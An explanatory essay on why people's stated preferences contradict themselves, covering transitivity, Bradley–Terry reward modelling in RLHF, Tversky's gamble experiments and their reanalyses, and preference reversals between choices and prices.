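# Inconsistent human preferences and what they reveal about how preferences are elicited

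## What is an inconsistent preference, and what could cause one?

Preference elicitation is any procedure for getting a person to state or show a preference, such as asking her to choose between two options, or to rate, price or rank them. Economists use it to value things nobody sells, survey researchers use it to measure opinion, and AI developers use it to train chatbots. All of them find that people contradict themselves. Someone might pick A over B on Monday and B over A on Thursday. She might choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, or name a higher price for the option she has just turned down. In the broad sense, her preferences are inconsistent when no single fixed ranking of the options would account for all her answers.

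Such contradictions could mean either that she has a ranking and the method of asking distorted it, or that she never had a complete ranking to report. The difference matters in practice because a better method of asking can recover a ranking she already has, but if she has no complete ranking, the method can only create one.

### Rankings and numbers

Decision theorists define preference using the comparison "at least as good as". A person prefers A to B if she finds A at least as good as B but not B at least as good as A, and she is indifferent if she finds each at least as good as the other. Her comparisons among a set of options together make up her preference relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the two conditions theorists usually place on this relation. Completeness requires that, for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between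 them. Transitivity requires that if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then she also finds A at least as good as C.

Together these conditions determine whether numbers can represent a person's preferences. With a finite set of options, each option can be given a number (higher for the preferred option, equal for a tie) if and only if her preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness is necessary because any two numbers are either equal or unequal. If she leaves a pair unranked, unequal numbers would imply a preference she lacks, and equal numbers would imply a tie she doesn't feel. Transitivity is necessary because if she preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, A's number would have to be higher than itself. When both conditions hold, each option's number can be the count of options that it is at least as good as.

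Scores of this kind show only the order of a person's preferences, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 describe the same preferences as scores of 1, 2 and 300.

It is doubtful that real people's preferences are complete when the options differ in kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, and it is questionable whether anyone should be able to rank those. Whether preferences are complete depends largely on what a preference is. If it is only a disposition to choose, as in the "revealed preference" tradition in economics, preferences are automatically complete, because a person who must choose will choose. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice, and on that view a person can choose without having made the judgment. Forced choices therefore produce data that look complete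 even when the person's preferences are not.

Transitivity has stronger defences. The best known is the "money pump", in which someone with circular preferences pays for a series of trades that returns her to where she began. But suppose a buyer is comparing three cars, and speed stands out when she compares the first with the second, safety when she compares the second with the third, and beauty when she compares the third with the first. The philosopher Larry Temkin sees no reason why her preferences should then be transitive. John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described car should not depend on which car it is compared with.

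### From raters' answers to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on such judgments in three steps. First, raters, the people a developer pays or asks to judge AI outputs, compare several outputs for the same prompt. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the outputs that raters preferred. Finally, the developer trains the original model to produce outputs that score well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes using this method, with about 40 contractors, to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that developers also reward outputs that a program can check, such as answers to mathematics problems, while RLHF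 dominates the stage that shapes style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify".

A reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It sets the chance that a rater chooses A over B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, three points 95%. To fit the reward model, the developer searches for the scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

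Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that a rater has a fixed true score for each output. Each time she looks at an output, a random error raises or lowers its apparent value, and she picks whichever output looks better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, these assumptions give exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. The model therefore allows contradictory choices, but only those caused by random errors around a fixed score.

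The Bradley-Terry model makes strong assumptions about a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive, one number captures them, only the difference between two numbers affects the choice, and one comparison has no bearing on another. The model also requires more than the ordinary theory of preference does, because the distances between scores matter as well as their order. For example, if a rater picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the model implies that she picks A over C 88% of the time. It cannot represent a rater who usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which is the main criticism of it in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026).

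*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists among RLHF's inherited assumptions that human preferences exist and that all of them can be measured. In *Lecture 8*, part of the teaching material for his book, Lambert traces the single score to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which adds two conditions to completeness and transitivity so that the numbers can also rank gambles. He argues that raters meet essentially none of the four conditions, since their preferences drift, depend on framing and are sometimes circular. That is probably too sweeping. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) also criticize RLHF data severely, but they grant in *Position* that stable preferences plausibly lie behind many rating tasks, especially those where one output is clearly better.

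The format of the question can also hide a contradiction before training starts. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine outputs at once. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons, which can't form a circle because each output is ranked above everything below it. The data will therefore be transitive even if the rater's preferences were circular.

The fact that a rater has no preference can be lost from the data in a similar way. In early experiments with simulated robots and Atari games, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed raters pairs of video clips a second or two long. Raters could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they were unable to compare them. The researchers counted each tie as half a vote for each clip and left the "unable to compare" answers out of the data.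 Other interfaces don't let raters decline to choose. An early interface for Anthropic's Claude, which Lambert describes, had an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so every answer favored one option over the other.

### Four signs of inconsistency

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether to have an operation that a surgeon has recommended, and a rater compares three answers. Answer A explains the risks most fully, answer B is the clearest, and answer C is the kindest.

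Inconsistency is plainest when a rater answers the same question differently on different occasions, such as by picking A over B in one session and B over A in another, even though nothing changed in between. Ghafouri and colleagues found one rater who had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

In a cycle, a person picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. This inconsistency is harder to spot because she never gives two different answers to the same question.

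In a preference reversal, she chooses A over B when she sees them side by side but gives B the higher score when she rates each answer separately. Her preference also sometimes shifts with wording or order, even though nothing of substance has changed. She might favour A when it gives the operation's survival rate as 90% but B when A gives the mortality rate as 10%, or favour whichever answer she reads first. Both kinds of inconsistency violate procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking give the same order of preference.

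All four signs concern one person. A pool of raters can produce a circle even if each of them is consistent. If one rater ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This circle comes from combining their votes, so we can't infer from it whether any of the three has a ranking.

### Five causes of one contradiction

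A rater who answers each question once might choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. At least five quite different kinds of rater could produce this cycle.

One of them has a settled ranking, A then B then C, but made a random error on the last pair. Such errors need not be rare. If the Bradley–Terry model describes her exactly and her scores are spaced one point apart, her choices will still form a cycle in about one of every eight passes through the three pairs. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a cruder kind of error. They assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, however much better one clip is, because people make some mistakes even on easy pairs.

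Another rater has the same settled ranking, but the way she was asked biased her answer. She thinks A is only slightly better than C, and she leans towards whichever she reads first. The interface showed her C first, so she chose C over A, which made her answers circular. Showing A first would remove the circle. The error is systematic, so asking her a hundred times with the same layout could produce the same wrong answer every time.

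Her preference may also change with context. When she judged A against B and B against C, she had been checking facts all morning, and she cared most about a full account of the risks, then about clarity. Before the last pair, she read a message from a frightened patient, and now she cared most about kindness. She had a ranking at each moment, but it changed. It would be odd to call her last answer an error, since it was what she thought. Psychologists describe many preferences as constructed, meaning that people form them while answering, based on whatever the question draws their attention to.

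A rater with an incomplete preference cannot weigh a fuller account of the risks against a kinder one, or either against a clearer one. The interface has no button for this, so she picks an answer anyway. If she picks at random each time, the chance of a circle is one in four, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices are circles. (A rater who found all three answers equal would do the same, but any small improvement to one answer would break her tie.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes three kinds of incompleteness. In the first, more thought or information would fill the gap in exactly one way. In the second, there are several ways to fill it, and nothing yet determines which she will take. In the third, she has no way to compare the advantages on a common scale, so the gap stays. Only the first kind has a hidden ranking that a method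 that gave her more time or information could find.

Finally, her preferences may be stable but circular. The same entry has an example about boxes of Christmas ornaments that can be adapted to the three medical answers. Suppose that the rater disregards differences too small to notice. A is noticeably fuller than B, B is noticeably clearer than C, and C is noticeably kinder than A. On each of these qualities, the third answer falls in between, too close to either of the others for her to notice a difference. She therefore notices only one difference in each pair, and prefers A to B for fullness, B to C for clarity, and C to A for kindness. She would make the same three choices next week, in any order and on any interface. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) similarly attributes cycles among raters to different attributes dominating different comparisons.

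Consistency checks alone will not distinguish these raters. Ghafouri and colleagues propose to divide raters' answers into non-attitudes (answers from someone with no opinion), constructed preferences, measurement artefacts and genuine preferences, largely by testing whether an answer survives repetition, rewording and a change of order. Those tests would catch a good deal, but the rater with the stable circle would pass all three even though no set of scores can represent her preferences. The rater who slipped would sometimes fail the repetition test despite having a consistent ranking.

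The Bradley–Terry model, when fitted to the cycle alone, treats all five raters like the one who made a mistake. Telling them apart requires more data. A researcher could repeat the question, reverse the order of the pair, ask for a price instead of a choice, repeat the comparison with its context held fixed, add an "I can't say" button, or offer a slightly improved version of one answer. Which causes can each of these observations distinguish?

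## When people choose in circles, are their preferences circular?

The oldest way to test whether people's preferences are circular is to ask them the same questions many times. Circular preferences should produce the same circle repeatedly, while mistakes should produce it only some of the time. The psychologist Amos Tversky published an experiment of this kind in 1969, and researchers still disagree about how to interpret data like his.

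### Tversky's five gambles

*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes Tversky's experiment and reanalyses its results. Tversky used five gambles, each paying either a prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Each step up the table adds 25 cents to the prize and lowers the chance of winning by 1/24. Tversky drew the chances as slices of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked nearly alike. On average, gamble a pays about $1.46 and gamble e about $1.83.

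Tversky suspected that some people compare the chances of winning first. If the chances differ by more than some threshold, they take the gamble with the better chance. Otherwise they take the one with the bigger prize. Psychologists call this rule a lexicographic semiorder. Suppose a person's threshold is 2/24. The chances for a and b differ by 1/24, so she takes a for its bigger prize. The chances for b and d differ by 2/24, which is still within the threshold, so she takes b. But the chances for a and d differ by 3/24, so she takes d for its better chance. She has chosen a over b, b over d, and d over a. The rater with the stable circle in the previous section followed a similar rule.

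Tversky began with a short test of 18 students and kept the eight whose answers suggested such a rule. They saw each of the ten possible pairs 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other gambles mixed in. They had to choose one gamble each time and could not call a pair equal. One student chose a over b in 75% of trials, b over c in 85%, c over d in 80%, and d over e in 85%. Those choices suggest that the student would easily favor a over e, but the student chose e over a in 85% of trials.

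Nobody chose the same way every time, so Tversky needed a definition of preference that allowed for variation. He said a person preferred one gamble to another if she chose it more than half the time. Transitivity then becomes weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if she chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, she also chooses A over C at least half the time. Tversky concluded that five of the eight students significantly violated it.

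The evidence for that conclusion turned out to be weak. With only 20 trials, someone who picks at random will choose a given gamble 12 or more times about a quarter of the time. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found a mistake in Tversky's significance test, and after correcting it, only one of the eight students still had a significant violation. Using more accurate methods, Ranyard and colleagues found significant violations in three.

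### The adviser who always picks the nearest place

More trials might have settled the statistical question. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober raised the more basic objection that even a perfectly reliable circle of majority choices need not come from a circular preference.

In their example, a graduate student called Jim meets his adviser three times a week. Each time he offers her two of three meeting places: the alumni center (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). Over 30 offers of each pair, she picks A over B 20 times, B over C 20 times, and C over A 20 times. Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, and Jim begins to doubt her rationality. But she always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught. On Mondays she teaches beside A, and B is the next nearest, so she ranks them A, B, C. On Wednesdays she teaches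 beside B, and her ranking is B, C, A. On Fridays she teaches beside C, and it is C, A, B. A therefore beats B on two of the three days, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

She never has a circular preference. The circle appears only when Jim combines her choices from different days, just as one appeared in the combined votes of the three consistent raters.

Regenwetter and colleagues generalize the example into what they call a mixture model. A person has a complete ranking of the options on each occasion, but the ranking may differ from one occasion to the next. The rate at which she chooses A over B, written P(A,B), is the total probability of the rankings that put A above B.

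A model that lets the ranking change freely might seem able to explain any set of choices, but it can't. Take any single ranking and work out a score for it. Add 1 if A is above B, add 1 if B is above C, and subtract 1 if A is above C. If A is above B and B is above C, then A must also be above C, so the score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. In every other ranking at most one of the two additions applies, so again the score is no higher than 1. Her choice rates are averages over her rankings, and an average of numbers that never exceed 1 cannot exceed 1 either. Therefore

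P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1

This is the triangle inequality. For Jim's adviser the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1, so she just satisfies it. Jim's friend Bob has an adviser who violates it, although his choices look far more sensible. He chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. All three rates are above half, so they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1, which is above the limit of 1. If he chose from a ranking on each occasion, he would put B above A only 10% of the time and C above B only 10% of the time. His ranking would then be A, B, C at least 80% of the time, so no collection of rankings could produce a rate of 70% for A over C.

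Five options give 20 distinct inequalities of this kind. Any choice rates that satisfy all 20 could have come from a mixture of rankings. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied them to Tversky's data, six of the eight students had choice rates that violated at least one inequality. Only one student's violations were clearly larger than chance would explain, and another's were borderline (p = 0.05).

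The student described above, who chose e over a in 85% of trials, broke six of the inequalities, but by small margins. For instance, the student chose a over d 45% of the time and d over e 85% of the time. Under the inequality, the student should then have chosen a over e at least 30% of the time, or in six of 20 trials, but did so in three. The student with the clear violation chose a over d 60% of the time and d over e every time, so should have chosen a over e at least 60% of the time, but did so only 25% of the time.

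Regenwetter and colleagues then ran their own version with 18 unscreened undergraduates. Each student chose 20 times between every pair in three sets of gambles: Tversky's originals with updated prizes, a set in which all five gambles had the same average payout, and a set with prizes such as coffee, sandwiches and paperback books. Only two of the 54 resulting data sets departed significantly from the mixture model, and a test with a 5% error rate would flag two or three by chance. They concluded that there is little evidence of circular preferences, although they counted at least 110 studies since 1985 that cited Tversky as having shown them.

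Luck is a less plausible explanation than those totals suggest, because both departures came from the same student and each had a p-value below 0.01. Still, one student in 18 is a much smaller share than five in eight.

The paper also attributes the circles partly to the forced choice, because a student with no preference between two gambles will tend to pick each about half the time. Rates near one half are the most likely to form a majority circle by chance.

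### Measuring the errors

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence for circular preferences was weak, but objected to using choice rates to judge the matter at all. Suppose two people each go through the three pairs 100 times. The first, like Jim's adviser, always has a ranking, which is A, B, C on 33 passes, C, A, B on 33, and B, C, A on 34. The second never has a ranking. She chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A on 66 passes, and makes the opposite choices on the other 34. Both people make each of the choices A over B, B over C, and C over A about two thirds of the time, and both satisfy the triangle inequality, even though only the second person's preferences are ever circular.

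Telling them apart requires a record of each person's choices within each pass. That record no longer exists for Tversky's data, so nobody can check which of the two his students resembled.

The triangle inequality can also go wrong in the other direction, because the mixture model doesn't allow for mistakes. Bob's adviser might have a single fixed ranking, A, B, C, and choose wrongly on 10%, 10% and 30% of occasions for the three pairs, which would give his rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, make the same point with error rates of 5%, 5% and 25%. It would be odd to make the most mistakes on the pair furthest apart in the ranking, but the inequality alone can't rule that out.

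Birnbaum measures the errors directly, using what he calls a true-and-error model. The model assumes that a person's true preferences, which may or may not be circular, stay the same within a block of questions but may change between blocks. On each pair, she has some chance, e, of choosing against her true preference. To estimate e, the researcher asks the same question twice within a block. The person's two answers differ if she makes a mistake on exactly one of them, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). If the answers differ 18% of the time, e is 10%.

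A researcher who knows the error rates can calculate how many circles to expect from errors alone. Suppose a person truly ranks the options A, B, C and makes a mistake 10% of the time on each pair. She will choose in a circle if she errs only on A against C, which happens on 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1% of passes, or if she errs on both of the other pairs but gets A against C right, which happens on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9%. So about 9% of her passes will be circular even though her preferences are not, and only circles beyond that rate suggest something other than error.

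In 2007 Birnbaum and Gutierrez used this approach with 327 people, who chose between versions of Tversky's gambles with prizes 100 times larger. The estimated error rates ran from 4% to 13%, depending on the pair of gambles. After allowing for these errors, the researchers estimated that only about 1% of people had truly circular preferences among the three gambles they analysed. Of the 183 people who answered most consistently, 141 showed the same transitive pattern and 17 showed its opposite.

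Birnbaum also found evidence against an assumption behind Regenwetter and colleagues' significance test, that each choice draws on a new ranking independent of the last. For 15 of their 18 students, choices made close together in time were more alike than choices made far apart. The probability of finding this in so many students by chance is 0.004. The students' preferences seem to have drifted over the session rather than changing from question to question.

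In the same data he found one student who chose much as Tversky had predicted. The student chose a over b 90% of the time, b over c 85%, and c over d 80%, but then chose d over a 80% of the time. The whole circle appeared in 12 of 20 passes, whereas independent draws from a set of rankings would produce it in at most about six (32%). The student's result on the triangle-inequality test had not been significant (p = 0.09). Birnbaum left open whether the circle was real, since four gambles can be picked from five in five ways, which gives five chances to find something like it.

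Ranyard and colleagues found many more circles in a larger reanalysis that combined Tversky's experiment with four replications, which together had usable data on 90 people. The best-supported model violated weak stochastic transitivity for 41 of them and the triangle inequality for 27.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Birnbaum's 1%. Selection explains part of the gap, because 13 of the 90 people were selected using a screening test for circular choices. The method probably explains more, because Ranyard and colleagues fitted their models to choice rates and so did not separate a person's errors from her true preferences, whereas Birnbaum does.

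But random error cannot easily explain another of their results. In four of the studies, researchers could use one set of a person's choices to predict whether she would violate weak stochastic transitivity in another set. Of the 29 people they expected to violate it, 20 did, compared with only five of the 31 they did not. A tendency that carries over from one set of questions to another is unlikely to be noise, although it could still come from a regular change of ranking like that of Jim's adviser.

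Some of the circular preferences Tversky reported may be real but follow a different rule from the one he proposed. Ranyard and colleagues compared his threshold rule with a more gradual model, in which people weigh the difference in prizes against the difference in chances, and which of the two counts for more changes as the gambles get further apart. Among people whose data favoured a circular model, the evidence favoured the gradual model for 31 and the threshold rule for four, and was inconclusive for six.

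Birnbaum has separate evidence against the threshold rule. In his work with Gutierrez, an estimated 95% of people preferred a 5% chance of $4.25, with $3.25 otherwise, to a 5% chance of $7.25, with $1.25 otherwise. When both gambles instead gave a 95% chance of the larger amount, only 7% preferred the first. The chances were equal within each pair, so a person following the rule would have ignored them and made the same choice both times.

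Birnbaum guesses that any real circles in people's choices come from misperception. When two slices of a wheel showing the chances of winning are almost the same size, people may see them as identical and choose the bigger prize. The circle would then come from how the question was asked, and printing the chances as numbers might be enough to remove it.

### Circles made of fast choices

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tried to get past this impasse by looking at how long people take to choose. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people choose faster and more consistently when they strongly prefer one option. A slow choice suggests a near-tie, where a small random error could tip the decision either way. So if errors caused a circle, at least one of the choices in it should be slow. A circle made only of fast choices is hard to explain as random error, because error would have had to overturn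 a clear preference in most of the repetitions.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied this idea to two existing experiments. In one, by Davis-Stober and colleagues, 60 people each made 960 choices between simple gambles. In the other, by Kalenscher and colleagues, 30 people each made 200 such choices while lying in a brain scanner. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues counted a pair of gambles as fast for a person if her average time on it was below her own median. They then looked at every possible cycle, including cycles of more than three gambles.

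| | Davis-Stober data | Kalenscher data |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cycles that violated weak stochastic transitivity | 20.56% | 15.42% |
| Violations in which every choice was fast | 54% | 90% |
| Violations that the stricter test confirmed | 19% | 40% |

The speed of the circular choices is evidence against random error, but it doesn't rule out a change of ranking. Jim's adviser would choose quickly too, since she can see at once which building is closer. The authors therefore developed a stricter test that deals with both explanations.

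A person passes the test for preferring A to B only if she chose A at least as often as B among the choices she made within one second, within two seconds, and so on for every time limit. Since faster choices reflect stronger preferences, her average strength of preference must then favour A, whatever form her errors take, as long as they average out to zero.

The example of Jim's adviser shows why this matters. If the nearest place scores 2 each day, the next nearest 1, and the furthest 0, A leads B by one point on Mondays and Fridays, and B leads A by two points on Wednesdays. She chooses A more often, but her strongest preference, and so her fastest choice, is for B. Under the test, she would not count as preferring A.

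No other timetable could give her a circle of positive average leads either. If every place has a score each day, then A's average lead over B, B's over C, and C's over A must add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. When response times show a positive average lead at every step of a circle, a mixture of ordinary rankings cannot have produced that circle. The paper calls this a revealed transitivity violation.

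Two people from the Kalenscher data show the difference between an inconclusive circle and a revealed violation. One chose a 29% chance of $500 over a 32% chance of $475 in 55% of trials, the $475 gamble over a 35% chance of $450 in 80%, and the $450 gamble over the $500 gamble in 60%. Her choice rates form a circle, but her response times on the last pair didn't satisfy the condition, so the circle counts as inconclusive. The other person chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, the $425 gamble over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%, and the $450 gamble over the $400 gamble in 60%. This person's response times satisfied the condition on all three pairs, so the circle is a revealed violation.

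The stricter test could identify a preference at every step for only 21% of the possible cycles in the Davis-Stober data and 54% in the Kalenscher data. Of these testable cycles, an average of 19% per person were circular in the Davis-Stober data and 14% in the Kalenscher data. People varied widely, and in the Kalenscher data some had no revealed violations while for others half of the testable cycles were circular. In a typical circle, people repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then gave up the better chance to get the bigger prize back once the accumulated difference was large.

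Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that neither inattention nor time pressure explains the violations. People who make hundreds of choices may stop paying attention, but inattention usually makes people slower, and violations were no more common in the second half of a session than in the first. People may also have been rushed by a four-second limit, which applied to all of the Kalenscher choices and half of the Davis-Stober ones. But only about 1% of choices ran over the limit, and in the Davis-Stober experiment, violations were about as common without it.

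In 2018 Butler and Pogrebna reported circular preferences based on tests of both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality. Birnbaum replied that a mixture of changing rankings and occasional errors could explain their data. The stricter test is meant to rule out that explanation too.

The authors' claim that their results settle the debate seems too strong, since the test depends on a stable link between how strongly people prefer an option and how quickly they choose it. If Jim's adviser were in a hurry on Mondays and Fridays, she would choose quickly on those days however small the difference in distance, and the test could indicate preferences she doesn't have.

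The test also assumes that errors average out to zero, but some distortions don't. If two unequal slices of a wheel always look the same size to someone, she will quickly and reliably choose the bigger prize, so a circle caused by the visual error Birnbaum describes would count as a revealed violation. Given the response times, some people's circles are very likely more than noise, but the same people might not choose in circles if the experimenter displayed the gambles differently.

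### How serious is a circle?

Regenwetter and colleagues show that counting a person's cycles is a misleading way to measure how inconsistent she is. Suppose she compares 102 options, numbered 0 to 101, and prefers the higher number in every pair except one. If the exception is that she prefers 0 to 2, she has one cycle of three: 2 over 1, 1 over 0, and 0 over 2. If the exception is instead that she prefers 0 to 101, she has 100 cycles of three, because each of the 100 numbers in between completes one. In both cases, changing one answer would make her consistent.

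Something similar happened in their experiment. The student who significantly violated the mixture model produced 29 circular triples with one set of gambles and 46 with another. Another student, whose choice rates fitted the model perfectly, produced 49.

Economists often measure the cost of the inconsistency instead, using an index that Sydney Afriat proposed in the early 1970s. It applies to people who spend a budget at varying prices. Suppose someone has $10 and buys bundle X when she could have had bundle Y for $9.50. Later, at different prices, she spends $10 on Y when she could have had X for $9.50. Each purchase implies that she would rather have what she bought than the other bundle plus 50 cents, so the two purchases contradict each other. If both budgets were only $9.50, neither rejected bundle would have left her with any money, and the contradiction would disappear.

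Afriat's cost-efficiency index is the largest fraction by which all the budgets can be multiplied so that no contradictions remain. Here it is 0.95, so her inconsistent choices wasted up to 5% of her money. A cycle disappears when any one of its links breaks, so if X had cost $9.99 in the later purchase, cutting the budgets by 0.1% would have removed the cycle. A person can therefore have many cycles and still have an index close to 1.

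Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, calculated the index for 154 people from an experiment that Ahn and colleagues published in 2014. Each person made 50 decisions about how to divide a budget among three accounts, only one of which would pay out. The prices changed every time. Only 20 people, or 13%, were perfectly consistent.

Most of the others were nearly consistent. The median number of cycles was 10, and the median cost was 3.6% of the budget. At the 90th percentile, the number of cycles was more than ten thousand times higher, at 111,506, but the cost was less than four times higher, at 13.6%.

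Longer cycles were also rarely the main problem. All 134 inconsistent people contradicted themselves at least once over a single pair of bundles, as in the example of X and Y. Only 25 had a longer cycle that did not contain such a contradiction. For all but four of the 154 people, removing the contradictions over single pairs took exactly as much adjustment as removing every cycle.

When a person chooses X over Y and then Y over X, Dembo and colleagues interpret this as a failure of completeness, because someone with complete preferences would never do it, even if her preferences ran in a circle. But that is true only if she makes no mistakes and doesn't change her mind. Birnbaum uses different answers to the same repeated question to estimate how often people make mistakes.

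## Why do people choose one option but price the other higher?

Asking someone the same question twice can show how often she makes mistakes, but not whether the question biases her towards one answer. To find that out, a researcher has to ask about the same options in a different way. If procedure invariance holds, both ways give the same order of preference. In 1971 psychologists reported pairs of bets for which the two ways often gave different orders.

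### A safe bet and a long shot

One such pair is a 28/36 chance of winning $10 and a 3/36 chance of winning $100. The first is the safer bet and the second is the long shot. On average they pay similar amounts, $7.78 and $8.33. When people choose between them, most take the safer bet. But when they name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, most ask more for the long shot.

Someone might choose the safe bet over the long shot but value the safe bet at $7 and the long shot at $12. A trader could sell her the long shot for $12, let her swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for $7. She would lose $5 and end up with neither bet.

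Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) described the effect in *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. Many of their participants chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot, a pattern now called a standard reversal. Very few made the opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher. Carelessness alone did not seem to explain such a lopsided result.

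In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott expected the effect to disappear, or at least shrink a great deal, under stronger incentives and stricter controls. Experimenters can reward honest prices by drawing a random offer after a person has named her price for a bet. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells the bet for that offer. Otherwise she keeps the bet and plays it. Pricing too high may make her miss an offer she would have liked, and pricing too low may make her sell for less than the bet is worth to her.

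The reversals persisted, and later experimenters have reproduced them easily. Familiarity with the bets reduces them only partly. In *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Kim and Hoffman let people watch the bets being played before they answered. Standard reversals became less common but still outnumbered those in the opposite direction.

### Adding a sure sum

A reversal alone doesn't show which of a person's answers is inaccurate. They might even all be accurate, because her preferences could be circular. Suppose she prefers the long shot to $9, $9 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot. Answering accurately, she would price the long shot above $9 and the safe bet below $9, but still choose the safe bet.

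According to regret theory, which predicts such circles, people give extra weight to large differences between what they get and what they could have got. When someone compares the long shot with $9, the largest difference is between $100 and $9, so she takes the long shot. When she compares the safe bet with $9, winning $10 would leave her only $1 better off, but losing would leave her $9 worse off, so she takes the $9. She may still prefer the safe bet to the long shot, which completes the circle.

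Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, found a way to separate circular preferences from faulty prices. They added a sure sum between a person's two prices and had her choose between that sum and each bet. For the person who priced the safe bet at $7 and the long shot at $12, the sum might be $9. Her prices imply that she should take the long shot over $9, and $9 over the safe bet. Her two choices can turn out in four ways.

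| $9 or the long shot? | $9 or the safe bet? | Diagnosis | Share of standard reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $9 | Circular choices | 10.0% |
| $9 | $9 | Long shot overpriced | 65.5% |
| Long shot | Safe bet | Safe bet underpriced | 6.1% |
| $9 | Safe bet | Both bets mispriced | 18.4% |

Suppose she takes the $9 both times. Her three choices then give a consistent ranking, with $9 first, the safe bet second and the long shot last. Her $7 price for the safe bet fits this ranking, but her $12 price for the long shot is too high to fit, since she chose $9 over it.

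Participants chose the safe bet in 74% of cases but priced it higher than the long shot in only 34%. In 45% of cases they chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher, which is the standard reversal, and in 4% they did the opposite. Tversky and colleagues found that only a tenth of the standard reversals involved circular choices, while in about 84% participants overpriced the long shot.

In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) give several reasons for caution about this diagnosis. Tversky and colleagues sometimes paid participants by letting them play whichever bet they had priced higher. This rewarded people for putting the bets in the right order, but not for getting either price right, so it is risky to infer overvaluation from the prices. They also fixed the sure sums in advance, and a few preset sums could miss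 a person's circle, which might appear at $9 but not at $6. Finally, they asked each question only once, so random errors could have affected the sorting.

Loomes and Pogrebna therefore ran a much more thorough version, in which 184 people chose eight times between a 25% chance of £50 and an 80% chance of £12. They also chose between each bet and a range of sure sums, four times for each sum. From these choices, the researchers estimated the sum at which each person would take the bet half the time, and used it as the bet's value for that person. Each person also stated a price for each bet directly four times, with the random-offer method used to reward honesty.

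Only 13 people had a reversal based on the values inferred from choices, and 12 of those reversals were standard. Based on each person's median stated price, 118 people had a reversal, and 117 of those were standard. This supports Tversky and colleagues' conclusion that circular choices explain little of the effect. An earlier experiment with 101 people and a less extreme pair of bets had a similar result, with ten reversals based on inferred values, nine of them standard.

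Most of the gap came from the long shot. Its average stated price was £18.32, while its average inferred value was £6.55. For the safe bet the two figures were £8.87 and £8.18, so people slightly overpriced it too, whereas Tversky and colleagues had found some underpricing. The most extreme cases are hard to explain as close calls. Eighty-five people chose the safe bet all eight times but gave the long shot a median price of more than £12, which is more than the safe bet could pay.

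### Why would people overprice a long shot?

Tversky and colleagues explain the inconsistency by scale compatibility, the idea that people give more weight to a feature of an option when it is in the same units as their answer. A price is an amount of money, so people setting one focus more on the prize and less on the chance of winning it. A choice has no units, so it doesn't favour the prize in this way. The long shot has a much larger prize, so the extra focus on the prize raises its price the most.

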